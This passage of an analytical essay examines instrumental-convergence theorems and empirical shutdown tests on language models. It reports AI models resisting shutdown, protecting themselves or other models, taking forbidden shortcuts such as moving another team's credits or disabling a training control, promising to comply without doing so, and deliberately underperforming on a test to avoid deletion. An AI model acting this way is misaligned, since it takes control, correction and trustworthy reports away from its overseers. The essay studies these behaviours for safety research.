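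In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. This includes the choice between resisting shutdown and accepting it. With more than two acts the odds can be uneven, but each of n acts still has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best.

One of the three biases Gallow finds is toward acts that leave less to chance. It appears if the numbers for how much the agent values each world follow a bell curve. A gamble's value is an average over several worlds, so it is less often very high. For example, if an agent must choose between an act with one certain result and two separate coin tosses, the certain act is best for about 37% of desires and each coin toss for about 32%. It isn't obvious that gathering resources or improving one's own mind would leave less to chance, and Gallow suspects that self-improvement may leave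 more.

The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. If it keeps them, it gets the better of two worlds, and if it changes them, it gets a third. Keeping them is therefore best for two thirds of desires if all three worlds have the same distribution. Of the items on Bostrom's list, this one gets the most support from Gallow's analysis, but a later paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

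Finally, the agent favours acts that leave it more choices later. Gallow imagines a game that offers one prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. With ten prizes, nine in ten sets of desires favour waiting on the first day, because the agent is unlikely to want the first prize most. This is very close to the tendency Turner and colleagues describe, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a desire to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, Gallow's agent is likely to play, because the safe option leaves it with no more choices.

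Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to pursue survival, resources, technology or a better mind as such. This conclusion is weaker for shutdown, because if staying on leads to ten later choices and being off leads to none, Gallow's own argument about the prizes favours staying on. The odds therefore depend heavily on the decision the agent faces, and Gallow found no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions as well as desires.

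### Two kinds of power that nobody can rank

Tarsney reaches a conclusion more favorable to convergence. In Tarsney's decision trees, each position gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. Every assignment has some chance, except those that make the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney's definition includes the assumption that Turner and colleagues flagged in a footnote.

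If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If its set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller set in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Money and computing power might come close to extending the set this way, if they raise the chance of success at anything the agent tries. Tarsney also gives free information as an example, since an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as before.

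Real choices rarely fit these conditions, because most of them close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore looked for a measure that could rank every pair of positions, and proved that none can do so and still predict what random agents will choose. The proof compares two positions, which look like this when there are four possible outcomes:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
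- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6.

| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the veto because it mainly wants to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the boost to promote the one good outcome. We can't say which position a random agent will prefer without knowing which type is more common. Tarsney's average of the highest probabilities the agent could give to each set of outcomes doesn't settle the matter either, because both positions score about 0.65 even though each type of agent has a clear favourite.

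The difficulty disappears when an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, which Tarsney calls absolute power. In the example, absolute power is worth 1, the maximum, to both types of agent. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available probabilities, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goals. Suppose an agent with the boost could gamble on absolute power, but would get the worst outcome if it failed. The hard-to-please agent would accept up to a 1/2 chance of failure, and the easy-to-please agent up to 1/6. If the easy-to-please agent had the veto instead, it would already expect the best possible result and have no reason to gamble.

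Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. We may learn little from it about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people fall far short of that and seeking power has serious downsides and risks. An agent can also have absolute power without others losing any. If everyone in a group ordering pizza will go along with any suggestion, each person has absolute power over the toppings.

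Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that random agents favour a larger set of choices when nothing else differs, but that this settles few realistic decisions. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power over humanity would be serious cause for worry, whether or not power-seeking counts as a convergent goal.

### Counting as a starting expectation

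Turner and colleagues offer the count over orbits as what to expect in the absence of other information, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. They add that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suspect that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but no theorem in the paper shows that it is.

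This answers much of Thorstad's second argument. We know a great deal about how people grow up and what they come to value, so we don't expect Thorstad to rob the old lady. We may know much less about a new kind of AI system, and a starting expectation is more useful when there is little evidence to replace it. Once we have evidence about training, we should revise that expectation, possibly by a lot.

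The reply works less well against Dreamland, because the starting expectation depends on how we describe the world. Suppose we observe something in the training of the robot with eleven commands that is ten times as likely if the robot will accept shutdown as if it will resist. Our probability that it will resist falls from 67% to 17% if we began by counting final places, but only from 99.9% to 99% if we began by counting sequences of places.

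Defenders could narrow the range by using only descriptions that match how people actually write rewards. Turner thought these ways of specifying goals were flexible enough for the theorems to apply in the appropriate situations. This is more promising than counting every function that could be written down, but a trained system may not distinguish between outcomes the way its designers' reward did.

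More evidence would also help. Four independent observations of the same strength would reduce even the 99.9% to about 9%. But four shutdown tests on the same model might not be independent, since a model that detects one test may detect them all.

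## Shutdown tests on language models: what the measures do and do not predict

In the best-known shutdown test on language models, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

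When the researchers then told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that the models should do so even if it interrupted their task. It fell to 2% only when they said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

### Which instruction comes first

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why this behaviour occurs in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar quiz for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their criterion was stricter than Palisade's, because they counted Gemini as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that triggered the shutdown.

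| Version of the quiz | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must allow shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the quiz | 100% |

In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. The clearer instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, which showed no resistance in 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarified prompts had not eliminated resistance, and they were less effective than the new ones in Google DeepMind's version of the quiz.

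A strong general drive to survive does not easily explain the last row of the table. Shutdown removes all of the model's future options whether it comes before or after the quiz, but Gemini resisted only when it had something left to finish. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the results better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

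### Why the theorems don't predict these percentages

Krakovna and Kramar's example with nine rooms gave a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown, which is a share of possible goals. Palisade's figures are close to this, but they are shares of runs by one model with one prompt. To predict a share of runs, we would need information that the theorems don't provide for a language model: which states the model distinguishes, what goal it pursues in the quiz (or, if we don't know, a probability for each goal it might have), and how close it comes to pursuing its goal optimally.

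A simple calculation shows how much depends on the goal. Suppose the prompt leads a model to give finishing the quiz a weight of w and allowing shutdown a weight of 1 − w, and it can't do both. Suppose it also makes some errors, so that it resists with probability

1/(1 + e^(−20(2w − 1)))

The model resists in 98% of runs if w = 0.6, in half of them if w = 0.5, and in 2% if w = 0.4. A modest change in how the model weights its instructions can therefore produce swings as large as those in the experiments. The weights and the 20 are invented, but the example does not assume a general incentive to keep options open. Such an incentive could still exist and be weaker than a clear instruction.

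Retargetability doesn't supply the missing prediction either. We can treat the prompt as the parameter and swap which of its two instructions takes priority, the quiz or the shutdown. A model that follows the stated priority resists shutdown when the quiz comes first and complies when shutdown comes first, so each outcome occurs in one of the two versions.

The count changes if we consider all the tasks a user might prioritize. If nine out of ten such tasks require the model to keep running, a model that follows its instructions avoids shutdown for those nine. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made essentially this argument, saying that resistance in the quiz is instrumental convergence because the model has inferred that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. An explicit instruction can outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write one for every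 harmful action that might help with a task.

One of the post's authors replied by distinguishing two kinds of convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop its assigned task. In the general kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. The author thought instruction-following and narrow convergence were enough to explain the quiz results. The commenter answered that narrow convergence is the original worry, since the same reasoning applies to a great many tasks.

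The commenter is right that Omohundro's chess robot needs no separate survival drive. But the theorems about "most" goals are meant to help when we don't know the agent's goal, and the researchers wrote the quiz task themselves. The result shows that a model may resist shutdown to finish an assigned task, but it provides little evidence about what the model would do with a goal drawn from a wide distribution.

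### Unfinished work and doubtful requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested shutdown in more ordinary settings. They inserted stop requests into records of agents at work and gave the model a way to check whether each request carried the operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software issues, 3.6% on terminal tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers.

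Many of the failures look like attempts to finish a job. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Of the six kinds of request, a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three settings. This fits well with the models trying to finish their tasks, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. A model that valued its future options for their own sake would have as much reason to resist after the cancellation as before it.

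The models' doubts about who sent the request also mattered. In a smaller set of tests without signatures, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of terminal tasks, compared with 0% when it could check signatures. Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate rose from 11.7% with signatures to 47.5% without them. Signatures did not remove all resistance. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. But obeying every request is dangerous too. When Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. The theorems have no variable for whether an agent believes a request is genuine.

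### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

A more direct test of instrumental reasoning varies whether an action is useful. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included moving another team's cloud credits and disabling a control that would end a training run. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

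Models took a permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task, but only once when it was useless. Blocking the official procedure raised the use of a forbidden shortcut from 4 to 37 runs out of 210. The models were therefore responding to what the shortcut could achieve, as the informal convergence argument assumes.

Telling the models that success was critical had no effect. This is what we would expect if the higher stakes applied to the model's whole goal, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes an optimal policy. But if the higher stakes made the task more important relative to the rules, a maximiser should have broken the rules more often. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't measure the model's goal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that their results do not by themselves confirm the instrumental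 convergence thesis. A shortcut that is useful for one assigned task may not be useful for many final goals.

### When the agent's own future is at stake

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some agents respond to their own fate. It cites Turner and colleagues' shutdown theorem as part of the theoretical basis for its tests. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision that affects the agent itself, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own mistake. Fifteen models acted to prevent or delay the outcome the person needed, or at least protested, in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

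Four matched comparisons keep the decision the same but change its consequences. The percentages measure how often the agents acted against what the person needed.

| Decision | Consequence for the agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Answer a knowledge test honestly | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
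| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% if only the agent is lost | 54% if a clinic's only copy of its notes is lost too |
| Make a cost cut | 51% if it removes the agent | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

Unfinished work does not easily explain the first two comparisons, because the task is the same in both cases. The other two show that agents also resist to protect other things, sometimes more strongly than they do to protect themselves. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, agents cited their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, but still cited the task in 12%.

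POWER would predict less resistance to the restricted mode than to deletion, since an agent in that mode keeps more options than a deleted one. It is worse at predicting which decisions agents resist most. An agent that maximises POWER should resist deletion more than losing some of its access or computing power, because deletion leaves it with fewer options. But the agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of episodes, the highest rate for any type of decision, while resistance to accepting shutdown ranked near the middle. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ in other ways, and two of the nine types of decision have only two scenarios each.

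Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers also found models acting to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models were averse to harming other agents, perhaps because of what they learned from human writing. The theorems give no reason to expect this behaviour when the other model is of no use to the agent, because deleting that model leaves the agent's own POWER unchanged. A model that learned from people to protect others may have learned to protect itself in the same way.

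### Reward as a training signal

Turner now has a more basic objection to using the theorems for trained models. They represent an agent's goal as a reward function, but in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), Turner argues that reward is a tool for adjusting a network and does not automatically become what the network wants. In a simplified form of the training methods in question, each action changes the network's weights θ by

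Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s, and α sets the step size. Reward affects the update only through the advantage A, which measures how much better the result was than expected. The update makes the action more likely in similar situations if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose developers reward a model when its code passes a set of tests. The updates strengthen whatever computations produced the passing code. Those computations might involve caring about working software, passing tests or pleasing the user, or they might be habits that involve no goal. The update equation doesn't determine which. An optimal policy for the reward function may therefore not describe the trained model well, even if the model earns high reward.

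A model could still learn to pursue reward despite this argument. Language models are pretrained on text about reward functions, so if a model already reasons about how to get reward, reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning.

Turner also draws on an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that counting possibilities is not a sound way to predict what training produces. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of sums. Vastly more functions fit those sums but get others wrong than fit them and add correctly. A function picked at random from all those that fit would get only about one new sum in 20,000 right. Yet real networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen, because training doesn't pick uniformly among functions. In a footnote, Turner calls the papers on optimal policies and retargetability "irrelevant counting arguments".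 According to the essay, the belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers "misdirected thousands of hours" of Turner's work.

The argument about reward does not justify such a harsh judgement of the second paper. Turner and Tadepalli had already replaced optimality with retargetability, and the shutdown tests show that prompts can greatly change a model's behaviour. But the addition example does undermine any forecast that treats all goals as equally likely, including Krakovna and Kramar's.

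Turner's essay also explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about long training of that kind, the reply was that it could be "a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce agency. Developers now train many language models to carry out long tasks with tools, so the essay's optimism doesn't cover all the models in the 2026 tests. Clark, who is more sympathetic to the theorems, also calls it an open question whether the most advanced trained models internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

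### When states are strings of text

To compute POWER for a language model, we also have to decide what its states are, and the obvious choice is the text so far. If the model chooses from 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, and there is no limit on length, the same 50,000 tokens can follow any text. The states then form the same evenly branching tree as a log of past actions. If rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, every text therefore has the same POWER, whether the model takes over a data centre in it or says goodbye.

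The earlier example became a tree only when someone added the log, but a tree is a natural description of a language model's text. The same strings can follow a given text whatever happens in the outside world, so a model of the text alone can't show that some strings give the language model more control than others.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model. A request to send an email does nothing unless a program with access to the account carries it out. If the state includes that program and its permissions, shutdown does remove options, because the program stops passing text to the model and acting on its replies. The POWER we compute is then that of the model and program together.

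In 35% of the self-preserving episodes that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the agent promised to take the required step but never did. An evaluator who scored the tests from the conversation alone might have counted these agents as compliant.

Even with the program included, counting strings separately gives results as arbitrary as splitting Off into twenty states did. If a model can disable a shutdown script with any of 1,000 differently worded commands but can allow shutdown with only one, the count favours disabling the script by 1,000 to 1, even though the 1,000 commands all do the same thing. We therefore need a way to group strings by what they do.

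### Estimates from what agents do

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* groups texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers tested the method on two text games whose descriptions they had paraphrased in many ways. Treating each distinct string as a separate state gave typical errors of 0.30 bits in a gridworld and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With embeddings, the errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

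The method also avoids the assumption of optimality, because it estimates an "effective empowerment" based on the agent's own policy π:

E(π) = average over visited states s of I(a; s\* | s)

Here a is the action the agent takes in s, s\* is a state it reaches a random number of steps later, and I is the mutual information between them, as in ordinary empowerment. The researchers compared this quantity with the theoretical maximum and found that agents fell further short as the games became more complicated, so an estimate based on optimal play would have been increasingly misleading for these agents.

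In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o, now an old model, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The score approximates mutual information and can be negative, although true mutual information can't. The method wasn't given any information that logging in was important, so a monitor might use such scores to detect when an agent gains access to something.

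Agents with higher scores usually earned more reward across several web tasks, but a high score doesn't always mean useful control. One Qwen model scored highly on a simulated copy of Reddit partly because 40% of its runs went to outside websites. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smaller ones scored higher because they made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages.

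A low score can also mislead, because the measure reflects how much the agent's choices vary. Suppose an agent has an administrator's password, and using it has a lasting effect. If the agent uses the password half the time, its long-run effective empowerment for that choice is close to 1 bit. If it uses the password 99% of the time, the score is about 0.08 bits, and if it always does, the score is 0. Its access is the same in all three cases. Much of the variation in an agent's choices comes from the different tasks in its prompts. The proposed link between effective empowerment and average reward also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states. Using the agent's own policy removes the assumption of optimality, but the result still depends on a choice of goals.

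Suboptimal POWER is easier to measure in language models than in the Atari network in one respect, because a language model can receive a new goal in its prompt. Researchers could give the same agent many goals from the same starting point and average how well it achieves them, without knowing the best possible policy. They would still have to choose the goals. If the agent refused a goal or deliberately did badly, as some agents did on the knowledge test, the average would underestimate what it could do.
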